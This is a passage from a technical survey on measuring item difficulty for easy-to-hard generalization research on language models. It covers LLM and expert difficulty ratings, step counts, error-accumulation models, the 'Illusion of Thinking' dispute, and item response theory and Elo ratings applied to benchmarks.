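Averaging over roles probably works because it cancels out noise, as Li and colleagues suggest, rather than because the models imitate students well. Averaging over models is less practical than it looks, because Li and colleagues used students' results to decide which models were best, and on the medical questions adding weaker models made the ratings worse straight away. With 217 test questions, the difference between 0.60 and 0.63 in the last row is too small to mean much.

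If a model consistently underestimates difficulty, adding a constant to all its ratings corrects for this, and Brant and colleagues show that doing so reduces the error. However, the constant doesn't change the order of the questions, so a study that splits them at the median would still get the same easy and hard groups.

Training on labelled questions also has limits. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that the best entry in a 2024 competition to predict the difficulty of medical exam questions had a correlation of only 0.25. Its typical error was 0.299, compared with 0.311 for guessing the average every time. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt with 12,038 medical questions reached a correlation of 0.32. GPT-5 reached 0.36 on medical questions without any such training, so larger models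 have brought some progress.

### What rating errors do to an easy/hard split

Wang and colleagues' results show that which questions count as easy depends heavily on the rater. Their test set had 77 easy, 75 medium and 65 hard questions. A researcher who let GPT-4.1 choose the easy questions would get 50, of which three were actually hard. With GPT-5, the researcher would get 181, of which 37 were actually hard, and would have no questions labeled hard to test on.

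Rating errors also distort SGR. Suppose a study uses expert ratings that correlate at 0.6 with actual difficulty and splits the items at the median. If ratings and difficulty follow a joint normal distribution, about 30% of the items on each side belong on the other. Suppose also that:

- on truly hard items, the model gets 50% right with no training, 60% after training on easy items only, and 70% after training on hard items only;
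- on truly easy items, it gets 80% right with no training and 90% after either kind of training;
- training on a mixture gives results in proportion to the mixture.

With perfect ratings, SGR would be 10/20, or 50%. With the experts' ratings, the "easy" training set is 30% hard, which raises accuracy on truly hard items from 60% to 63%. The "hard" training set is 30% easy, which lowers it from 70% to 67%. The "hard" test set also contains 30% easy items, and the measured accuracies become:

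| Ratings | No training | "Easy" training | "Hard" training | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| 30% of items on the wrong side | 59% | 71.1% | 73.9% | 81% |

Errors in difficulty ratings can raise SGR by making the easy and hard training sets more alike, even if the model has not become any better at learning from easy data. If the ratings were completely random, both sets would contain the same mixture of problems and SGR would be 100%.

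This could explain part of the SGR of 0.98 that Hase and colleagues found with the expert score. It can't be the whole explanation, because the model they tested was less accurate on questions with higher scores, so the scores carry some information. They also left out questions with a score of 2, which reduces mislabeling. In the example above, dropping the middle 40% of items by rating would reduce the share of "hard" items that actually belong in the easier half from about 30% to 21%.

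## Can difficulty be read from the structure of a problem?

Researchers can estimate difficulty by counting something in the problem or its solution, such as the steps in a calculation or the disks in a puzzle, instead of asking people or models for ratings. Anyone who follows the same counting rule gets the same number, but a high count doesn't always mean a hard problem.

### Steps in a written solution

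Hase and colleagues counted the steps in GSM8K's human-written solutions and treated problems with 2–3 steps as easy, 4–5 as medium and 6–11 as hard. For StrategyQA, they counted the facts one has to combine, with 1–2 facts as easy, 3 as medium and 4–5 as hard. Working out whether Aristotle used a laptop, for example, requires two facts: when he lived and when laptops appeared. Comparing the dates could count as a third step.

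The same ambiguity affects arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, John's driver takes him 30 miles to work and 30 miles back, 5 days a week for 50 weeks a year. John pays $2 a mile plus a bonus of $150 a month, and the task is to calculate what he pays in a year. Hase and colleagues describe the problem as having eight steps. The correct model answer they print contains five calculations, or six if 2 × 30 × 2 is split into two multiplications. The problem is therefore medium or hard depending on how its solver writes out the arithmetic.

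The counts are still informative, since Llama-2-70b was less accurate on problems with more steps in both datasets. It is less clear whether short examples are good training for long problems. Hase and colleagues found that short examples mostly work well in a prompt, but transfer on GSM8K looked worse when the researchers adjusted the model's weights. They also cite earlier work by Fu and colleagues, in which GPT-3 models did better on both datasets after seeing examples with many steps rather than few.

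### Computation graphs and instance size

One can avoid depending on a particular writer by counting the steps of an algorithm. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, represent a calculation as a computation graph, in which each node is a value and arrows lead to it from the values that produced it. A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input. Long multiplication of 7 × 49 gives roughly this graph:

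| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| 0 | The digits 7, 4 and 9 |
| 1 | 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28 |
| 2 | From 63, the digit 3 to write down and the 6 to carry |
| 3 | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| 4 | 34 followed by 3, which is 343 |

The highest layer is the reasoning depth, here 4. Dividing the number of nodes by the depth gives the average parallelism, here 9/4 or 2.25. Dziri and colleagues also define a reasoning width, which they intend as the number of values a solver must keep track of at once. (Their formula actually gives the most common distance between a node and the inputs, which is a different quantity.)

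A graph describes one algorithm, and a problem can often be solved by several. Someone multiplying 7 by 49 can compute 350 − 7 instead, without carrying a digit. Language models also use other methods. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write out its working and tested it on products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size it wasn't trained on. Of its correct final answers, 82% had at least one error in the working, so the depth of the long-multiplication graph can't fully describe what the model was doing.

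The same study is an early test of easy-to-hard generalization. After training on about 1.8 million small multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen, but it failed on problems with deeper or wider graphs. GPT-4, without special training, got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, though both models are now old.

For computer-generated problems, the usual measure of difficulty is instance size, such as the number of digits in a number, the side length of a maze, or the number of houses in a logic puzzle or constraints in a timetable. In the Tower of Hanoi, size is the number of disks. The player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

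### How errors add up

Long solutions give a solver more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, regardless of what came before, and a single mistake ruins the answer. A problem with *k* steps then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^k$$

A solver that gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.98, independently of the others, solves 90% of five-step problems but only 36% of fifty-step problems, even though the steps are equally hard in both. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same model in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find the problem length at which the success rate falls to *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% success rate, that is about 34 steps at *p* = 0.98 and 69 at *p* = 0.99.

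If training on short problems raises *p* from 0.98 to 0.99, accuracy rises from 90% to 95% on five-step problems and from 36% to 61% on fifty-step problems. Easy data would seem to transfer very well, but only because the hard problems consist of more of the same steps. The result would be little evidence of transfer to problems that require a new idea.

How difficult a problem appears also depends on how answers are scored. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes models trained on the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks. On twelve disks, they got at least 99.75% of tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) right, yet their accuracy on whole solutions varied between training runs. A twelve-disk solution has 4,095 moves. If each move were one token and each token had a 99.75% chance of being right, a model would get fewer than one in 20,000 solutions entirely right.

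Real models violate all the assumptions behind *p*ᵏ. The success rate may fall as the task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns its totals were right less than half the time. Models made more mistakes when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in one go.

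Steps can also differ in difficulty. Forty-nine steps that never fail and one that succeeds 36% of the time give the same overall success rate as fifty steps that each succeed 98% of the time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured errors step by step in the Tower of Hanoi and in Checkers Jumping, where two rows of *n* pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time on the larger boards. Different models mostly struggled with different moves, so a move's difficulty depends partly on the model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly argues that most of the risk of error in ordinary text comes from a few key tokens.

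Finally, solvers can correct errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time and sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by *m* votes. If votes are independent and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

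$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^m}$$

With *p* = 0.98 and a margin of three votes, the error rate per step drops from 2% to less than 0.001%. Voting can't help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, as Pushkin and Abbé found on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping. Asking the model to plan several moves ahead did help there.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested a rival to *p*ᵏ on eight repetitive tasks, including multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. They suppose that small errors build up inside the model until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model can go wrong. For *q* = 2, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

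$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

This curve stays flat for short tasks, falls quickly and then levels off more slowly than *p*ᵏ. They report that a constant, independent error rate fits their data poorly, while their own formula fits most of it well. The table compares the three models, with *r* chosen so that the first two agree at 50 steps:

| Steps | Constant 98% per step | Accumulating errors (*q* = 2) | 98% per vote, margin of three |
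|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 99.996% |
| 50 | 36% | 36% | 99.96% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.5% | 99.6% |

### Long solutions and hard problems

A long solution does not always require much thought. In the Tower of Hanoi, every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, and every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. Someone who knows this rule can solve the puzzle with any number of disks, given enough time. Discovering the rule is harder, but a solver has to do it only once.

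A larger problem can also be easier than a smaller one. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Random problems are hardest near the point where half of them have a solution, which *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) puts at about 4.267 clauses per variable. Problems with far fewer clauses are easier because many choices work, and those with far more are easier because contradictions soon appear.

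*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows the effect for a conventional solver program on problems with 75 variables. The number of decisions the program made peaked near a ratio of 4.26 clauses per variable, or about 320 clauses. A problem with 600 clauses is almost twice as long but typically easier, so a study that sorted problems by number of clauses alone would put many of them in the wrong difficulty group. Size still matters, because problems near this ratio get harder as the number of variables grows.

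*Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) reports that models trained on problems close to the critical ratio did better across the whole range than models trained on problems drawn from all of it. The proposed reason is that fewer problems near the critical ratio can be answered from superficial patterns. If so, the easy problems were poor training data because models could solve them with shortcuts.

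### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) used puzzle size to argue that reasoning models have a basic limitation. It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks) and River Crossing. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and giving the models the algorithm made little difference.

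Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as the number of moves rose, but this pattern didn't hold across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing is rarer in training data, and they use size only to compare versions of the same puzzle.

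The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of it. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later explained that it was a joke and contained many mistakes. Each of its objections still deserves its own answer.

The objection that models ran out of room to write the moves can't explain a collapse at eight disks, because at about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the moves for twelve disks but not thirteen. Lawsen suggests that models cut long lists short by choice, but Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. This is also evidence against a constant error rate. If first errors typically came around move 40 in every puzzle, a model would complete 31 moves only about half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always did.

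The objection about River Crossing was correct. In this puzzle, *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The original tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which cannot be solved. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks, and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

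*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle can be solved in 197 crossings with almost no planning. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeatedly, until everyone is across, so no actor is ever without their agent. In the Tower of Hanoi, however, the model still struggled from about eight disks even when it had to write only a few moves at a time, so output limits were not the whole problem.

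In later studies, model performance depends heavily on how researchers set up the task. Raju and Netrapalli gave the models a simple rule for each Hanoi move and still saw accuracy collapse over long sequences, which they attribute to accumulated noise rather than a failure to reason. Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks by splitting up the task and voting. In Checkers Jumping, the accuracy of the models in the Apple study had collapsed at four pieces a side, or 24 moves. Pushkin and Abbé's method, which supplies the strategy and checks doubtful moves by looking ahead, let GPT-5.2 solve the puzzle with 17 pieces a side, or 323 moves, in 80% of attempts.

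The original results show that those models couldn't reliably carry out long procedures without help, but not that they couldn't reason. This is because the number of moves combines two kinds of difficulty, finding a plan and executing a known rule hundreds of times.

### Tools and the wording of the task

Step counts also depend on which tools the solver may use. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. For a solver that can write and run code, 15 disks are hardly more difficult than five. Shojaee and colleagues sensibly excluded tools to test the models' own reasoning, but their measure of difficulty therefore applies only to solvers without tools.

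Even the method given in the prompt can affect how hard a problem is for a model. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt on numbers of the same length.

A small change in the question can also make a puzzle harder without changing its size. Lawsen points out that a computer can quickly find a good solution to a Blocks World puzzle, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large cases. The Apple prompt called for the shortest solution, but the grader accepted any valid one.

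### Why researchers use generated puzzles

Generated problems are especially useful because researchers can choose their size and still know the answers. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), for example, uses a short recursive program to produce the best solution to the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. Where many solutions are valid, a simulator can check each move. Researchers can therefore make as many hard test items as they need, with almost no label noise, including items too hard for people to solve by hand. They can also generate new items that models are unlikely to have seen in training.

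To use size as a measure of difficulty, a study should keep the rules, tools and required method the same, and confirm that every item has a solution. It should also check whether solvers fail more often on larger items, because a problem with more steps is not necessarily harder. Even then, the results apply most directly to tasks with a known algorithm, while easy-to-hard training is meant for problems without one.

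## How is difficulty estimated from who solves what?

Grades, ratings and step counts are indirect ways of predicting which items solvers will fail. With enough solvers, researchers can count the failures instead. They record the results in a table with a row for each solver and a column for each item, such as this invented one for six models (1 means right, 0 means wrong):

| Model | Item X | Item Y | Item Z | Model's total |
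|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item's total | 5 | 3 | 1 | |
| Failure rate | 17% | 50% | 83% | |

The failure rate is the simplest measure from such a table, but it depends as much on the solvers as on the item. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, tries to separate the two by estimating solvers' abilities and items' difficulties together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Item Response Theory* that the large international school surveys PISA and TIMSS rely on IRT.

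### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, has one number for each solver and one for each item:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

A solver whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two extra units raise it to 88%. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Researchers usually set it by making either the average difficulty or the average ability zero.

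To fit the model, one looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. For the table above, models A, B and C get an ability of about 1.11 and models D, E and F get −1.11. The items' difficulties are about −2, 0 and 2. These numbers imply the following chances of success:

| | Item X (−2) | Item Y (0) | Item Z (2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of A, B and C (1.11) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 2 |
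| Each of D, E and F (−1.11) | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Sum over all six models | 5 | 3 | 1 | |

The sums equal the totals in the original table, and this is true of every such fit. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if solver *j* gets item *i* right and 0 otherwise, with $\theta_j$ for the solver's ability and $b_i$ for the item's difficulty. The probability of the whole table is the product of the probabilities of its cells. Setting the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $b_i$ to zero gives

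$$\sum_j y_{ij} = \sum_j \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

The left side of the equation is the number of solvers who got the item right. The right side falls as difficulty rises, and when every solver has attempted every item, it is the same function for all items. Ranking items by Rasch difficulty then gives the same order as ranking them by failure rate, with the same ties.

This still holds when a Bayesian fit adds the same prior assumptions about every item. It also holds for repeated attempts, as long as each model attempts every item the same number of times. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that only the number of successes matters if the attempts are independent.

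Papers often miss that when every model has attempted every item, the Rasch model's estimate of an item's difficulty depends only on how many models solve it. If the three strongest of six models solve one item and the three weakest solve another, both items get the same difficulty. Yet in their 2026 study of 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues reject the failure rate because difficulty should also depend on the capability of the models that fail an item. Kordi and colleagues also prefer IRT to average accuracy, but they used the Rasch model to sort items into ten bins by rank. They fitted each dataset separately to the models with results on it, so plain failure rates should have given almost the same bins.

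*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* includes a related theorem about solvers. If a solver's total score contains all the information in the table about that solver's ability, the chances of success must follow the Rasch model. Anyone who treats the total score as a complete summary of ability is therefore assuming the Rasch model.

### Distances and incomplete tables

The Rasch model spaces items differently than their failure rates do. For a solver of ability 0, raising the chance of failure from 50% to 51% takes only 0.04 units of difficulty, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes 0.70 units. This is sensible because the second increase roughly doubles the odds against success, while the first hardly changes them.

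However, the distances depend on the fitting method. Estimating abilities and difficulties jointly, as above, exaggerates the distances when there are few items. A method that first conditions on each solver's total puts items X and Z at −1.24 and 1.24 instead of −2 and 2, which keeps the order the same but shrinks the range by more than a third.

The model's main advantage is that it can compare the difficulty of items attempted by different solvers. Suppose 25% of solvers like A, B and C fail one item, while 75% of solvers like D, E and F fail another. Both items can still have a difficulty of 0, because the second group is weaker. Chen and colleagues give the practical example of adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each person's next question, so total scores are no longer comparable.

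This works because ability cancels out when one compares two items. For a solver who gets exactly one of them right, the odds that it is item 1 rather than item 2 are

$$\frac{P(\text{only item 1 right})}{P(\text{only item 2 right})} = e^{b_2-b_1}$$

whatever the solver's ability. In the table of six models, three solved X but not Y and one solved Y but not X. That gives a difference in difficulty of ln 3, or 1.1 units. If the Rasch model is right, a much stronger or weaker group would give the same difference, apart from chance.

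To compare two separate tests, researchers need something that the tests share. *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) describes how the makers of large exams such as the SAT make these comparisons. In one of the most popular designs, two groups of different ability take different tests that include a common set of "anchor" questions. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −0.5, 0.3 and 1.1 on test 1's scale and −1.6, −0.6 and 0.1 on test 2's scale. The gaps are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 1.0, so adding 1.0 to any difficulty from test 2 converts it to test 1's scale. A question at 0.4 on test 2 becomes 1.4. An anchor with a very different gap from the others probably doesn't work the same way in both groups and should be dropped.

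Common solvers can serve the same purpose. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. They gave each new question to models whose abilities they had already estimated, held those abilities fixed and fitted only the question's difficulty. Adding three new questions to each benchmark reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

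### Discrimination, guessing and ceilings

Larger IRT models give each item more parameters. The four-parameter version is

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

*b* is still the difficulty. The discrimination *a* controls how steeply success rises with ability, *c* is the chance that a very weak solver gets the item right by guessing, and *d* is the highest success rate any solver can reach. Fixing *d* at 1 gives the three-parameter model (3PL), and also fixing *c* at 0 gives the two-parameter model (2PL). If *a* is also the same for every item, the result is the Rasch model, or 1PL.

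With these parameters, it matters which solvers succeed. Suppose two items have *b* = 0 and no guessing, but the first has *a* = 2 and the second has *a* = 0.5. A solver of ability 1 has an 88% chance of solving the first and a 62% chance of solving the second. For a solver of ability −1, the chances are 12% and 38%. The first item is easier for strong solvers and harder for weak ones, so no single order of difficulty holds for everyone.

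Guessing has a similar effect. On a question with four options, a correct answer from a weak model is probably luck, so it gets less weight in the fit. If a model has a 5% chance of solving the question without guessing, and otherwise guesses, its correct answer counts as 0.17 of a success in the equation for the item's difficulty. For a model with a 95% chance, the figure is 0.99. Sun and colleagues included guessing for multiple-choice benchmarks, so their argument against failure rates is correct for those benchmarks, but not for ones with open answers, such as MATH.

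The ceiling *d* can help separate hard items from items with wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. For each item they compared two fits, one in which a sufficiently strong model always agrees with the key and one in which it never does. If the second fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong. Of the 200 items ranked as most suspicious by this method, 95% were mislabelled. Ranking items by failure rate (the share of models that disagreed with the key) gave 73.5%.

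Those percentages rely on reference labels that GPT-5.4 assigned by combining the judgments of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, both the method and the reference labels could wrongly mark the answer key as incorrect. The comparison with failure rates is still informative because both methods were scored against the same reference labels.

### One ability or several

All the models so far assume that a single number describes each solver. If one model is good at algebra and another at geometry, they may find opposite items hard. Multidimensional IRT gives each solver several abilities and each item a weight for each of them. With two abilities,

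$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+a_1\theta_1+a_2\theta_2)}}$$

where *d* now measures how easy the item is. A solver can make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other, and items no longer have a single order.

The evidence that one dimension is enough for language models is mixed. *Zipbench* (2026) sorted items by difficulty on four benchmarks and plotted the success rates of 20 models on each. Every curve had the same shape, high on easier items and low on harder ones, and stronger models' curves dropped at a higher difficulty. But the curves average over neighbouring items, so they can hide individual items that break the order. Land and Bikel found that reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers, consistently did better on tests of preferences and worse on factual tests than their overall ability predicted. The deviations were typically 0.2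 to 0.5 standard deviations of model ability.

Sun and colleagues also tried models with two and three abilities, but most of the fits never reached stable estimates. Twelve models may be too few to distinguish several abilities, so this doesn't show that there is only one. Chen and colleagues explain that rotating the axes of ability doesn't change any prediction, which would keep the estimates from stabilizing unless researchers fix the axes in advance.

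### Elo and Glicko-2

On websites where people solve problems for fun, everyone attempts different items and most users improve with practice. Such sites often use rating systems from chess. They treat each attempt as a match, which the solver wins by solving the problem and the problem wins otherwise. In the Elo system, the solver's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{problem}}-R_{\text{solver}})/400}}$$

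This is the Rasch curve in different units, with 400 rating points equal to about 2.3 Rasch units. After each match, both ratings move in proportion to the surprise:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K(S-E)$$

*S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the steps. If a solver rated 1500 attempts a problem rated 1700, the solver's expected score is 0.24. With *K* at 32, a solver who succeeds gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the problem loses 24, which leaves them at 1524 and 1676. A solver who fails loses about 8 points, and the problem gains 8.

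A fixed *K* treats a new problem like one that thousands of people have tried. Glicko-2, by the statistician Mark Glickman, gives each rating a deviation, which measures its uncertainty, and a volatility, which measures how erratic a player's results are. Suppose the solver in the example has a deviation of 50. If the problem is new and has a deviation of 200, losing the match lowers its rating from 1700 to about 1561 and its deviation to 180. If its deviation is only 50, its rating falls to about 1689. (Both figures assume a typical volatility of 0.06.)

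Glicko-2 also increases the uncertainty of a rating over time, which makes sense for a chess player, who may have improved. But a problem doesn't change, although its solution can become widely known. If the full record of attempts is available, fitting all the attempts at once uses the data better than updating the problem's rating one attempt at a time.

Neither system fully corrects for people choosing which problems to attempt. In a programming contest, many participants read a hard problem and never submit anything. If only submissions count as matches, the problem's rating reflects the people who thought they could solve it, so the problem will probably look easier than it is.

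### Easy2Hard-Bench

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, applied these methods to six datasets specifically to study easy-to-hard generalization:

| Dataset | Items | Solvers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mathematics contests (AMC, AIME, HMMT) | 3,975 | Contestants | IRT |
| Codeforces programming problems | 7,663 | Contestants | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess chess puzzles | 76,763 | Players | Glicko-2 |
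| GSM8K | 1,319 | Language models | IRT |
| ARC | 1,172 | Language models | IRT |
| Winogrande (common-sense questions) | 1,267 | Language models | IRT |

Codeforces, a programming contest website, publishes every contestant's submissions and rating history. Ding and colleagues computed problem ratings from this data and compared them with Codeforces's own. The chess site Lichess rates both players and puzzles with Glicko-2, so the researchers used its puzzle ratings.

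For the mathematics contests, the only data were the percentages of contestants who solved each problem. From these, IRT can't improve on ranking the problems within a contest by failure rate. Comparing contests required assuming that students who enter the same contest are equally able from year to year. The contest levels from Art of Problem Solving also served as a reference, so the comparison depends partly on a human scale.

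The language models' results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website with item-by-item results for thousands of models. Ding and colleagues searched step by step for a subset of these models whose average accuracy ranked the items as similarly as possible to human judgments of difficulty. The resulting difficulties therefore reflect both what models fail and what people consider hard.

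To check the fitted difficulties, 50 students compared pairs of items and judged which was harder, with five students judging each pair. The majority agreed with the fitted difficulties on 94% of pairs from GSM8K, 74% from ARC and 73% from Winogrande, where guessing would give 50%. This is weaker support than these figures suggest, because the models had been chosen to match human judgments and pairs whose difficulties were too close to separate were left out. The students also didn't have to solve anything, so the survey measured how hard the items looked.

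Individual scores can be very uncertain. An ARC question about what a thermometer reads in ice water has a difficulty of 0.52 ± 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could belong almost anywhere in the middle half. Ding and colleagues rescaled each dataset's scores to this range, but the chess puzzles and the mathematics problems have no items or solvers in common, so a score of 0.5 in one can't be compared with a score of 0.5 in the other.

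With these scores, they divided the training items of three datasets into seven groups by difficulty, trained a separate model on each group, and compared each result with training on a random mixture of the same size. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo for mathematics and small GPT-2 models for chess. Models generally gained most on test items about as hard as their training items. In mathematics, training on the harder groups did much worse than training on the mixture. The models were already old in 2024. The random-mixture baseline was a single training run per dataset, so any noise in it affected every comparison.

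### How evenly benchmarks cover the scale

Sun and colleagues used the distances on the Rasch scale to ask whether benchmarks contain a balanced range of difficulty. They studied 25 benchmarks. For the 21 that don't require a model to act as an agent, they chose 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, spread across a public leaderboard. Each model attempted each item 4 to 32 times. For the four agentic benchmarks, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models, with one attempt per task.

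They ran seven checks on each benchmark. Two tested whether the results varied enough to be informative. Two more measured how often a stronger model did worse than a weaker one on the same item, and how often a model did worse on an easier item than on a harder one. The other three tested whether the fitting procedure had converged. Every benchmark passed, but the limits were generous. They allowed up to 30% of comparisons to go the wrong way, and about 26% did on the medical benchmark MedQA.

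They then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance the items would have to move to be evenly spread. For example, four items at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 would have to move to 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, an average distance of 0.24. Ten of the 25 benchmarks scored at least 0.10. The most uneven was ScienceQA at 0.178, followed by a 500-item sample of MATH at 0.164.

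The average score on an uneven benchmark mostly reflects the difficulty levels where its items are concentrated, though this doesn't necessarily make the benchmark bad. In a test on eight mathematics benchmarks, items were removed from each to even out the spread of difficulty, and its ranking of models was compared with the ranking from the other seven. Agreement improved for five benchmarks and stayed the same for three. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, whereas removing items at random had almost no effect on it. The fitted distances therefore seem to contain some useful information.

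They also compared the Rasch model with the 2PL model, using a criterion that rewards close fit but penalises extra parameters. Rasch scored better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, and on the other four the 2PL estimates were less stable. This is a reason to prefer the simpler model with this amount of data, but it doesn't prove that all items discriminate equally well.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, instead estimated all four item parameters. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate the models' abilities and another to estimate the items' parameters. They applied it to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. It correctly predicted about 80% of held-out results, compared with 71% to 72% for conventional ways of fitting the four-parameter model. But an earlier neural method with only one parameter per item did as well, so the improvement probably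 comes from the networks rather than the extra parameters.

Zhou and colleagues report that the hardest items rarely have a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models have abilities well above 3.0, and conclude that the benchmarks are too easy. The four-parameter model makes this conclusion uncertain. If a strong model fails an item, the fit can assign the item a very high difficulty or a low ceiling, and 12 right-or-wrong results are far too few to tell which is correct. They also note that sets such as GPQA Diamond challenged many of the models.

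### The choice of solvers

If every solver gets an item right, or every solver gets it wrong, the Rasch equation has no finite solution. For example, if no solver gets the item right, every solver's predicted chance of success must be zero, which happens only at infinite difficulty. A Bayesian fit still produces a difficulty estimate, but the prior assumptions determine how far it lies from those of the other items. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, or 8% of their collection, because every model except the reward models gave the same answer. Most were items that all of those models got right.

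For easy-to-hard studies, the bigger problem is items that nobody solves. They all tie for hardest, whether they are slightly beyond the best solver, far beyond it or mislabelled, and only stronger solvers can separate them. Items that every solver gets right all tie for easiest, which is why Zhou and colleagues deliberately included a few weak models.

A large group of models also gives less information about difficulty than the same number of independent solvers would. Kordi and colleagues had more than 4,000 models for each dataset, but many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few originals, and even unrelated models are trained on much of the same text. If one popular original fails an item, hundreds of its copies may fail it too. If the results of any two models on an item still correlate at 0.1 after accounting for ability and difficulty, the failure rate among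 5,000 models is only about as precise as one from ten independent models.

Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. This removed near-copies, but the most similar pair still correlated at 0.78.

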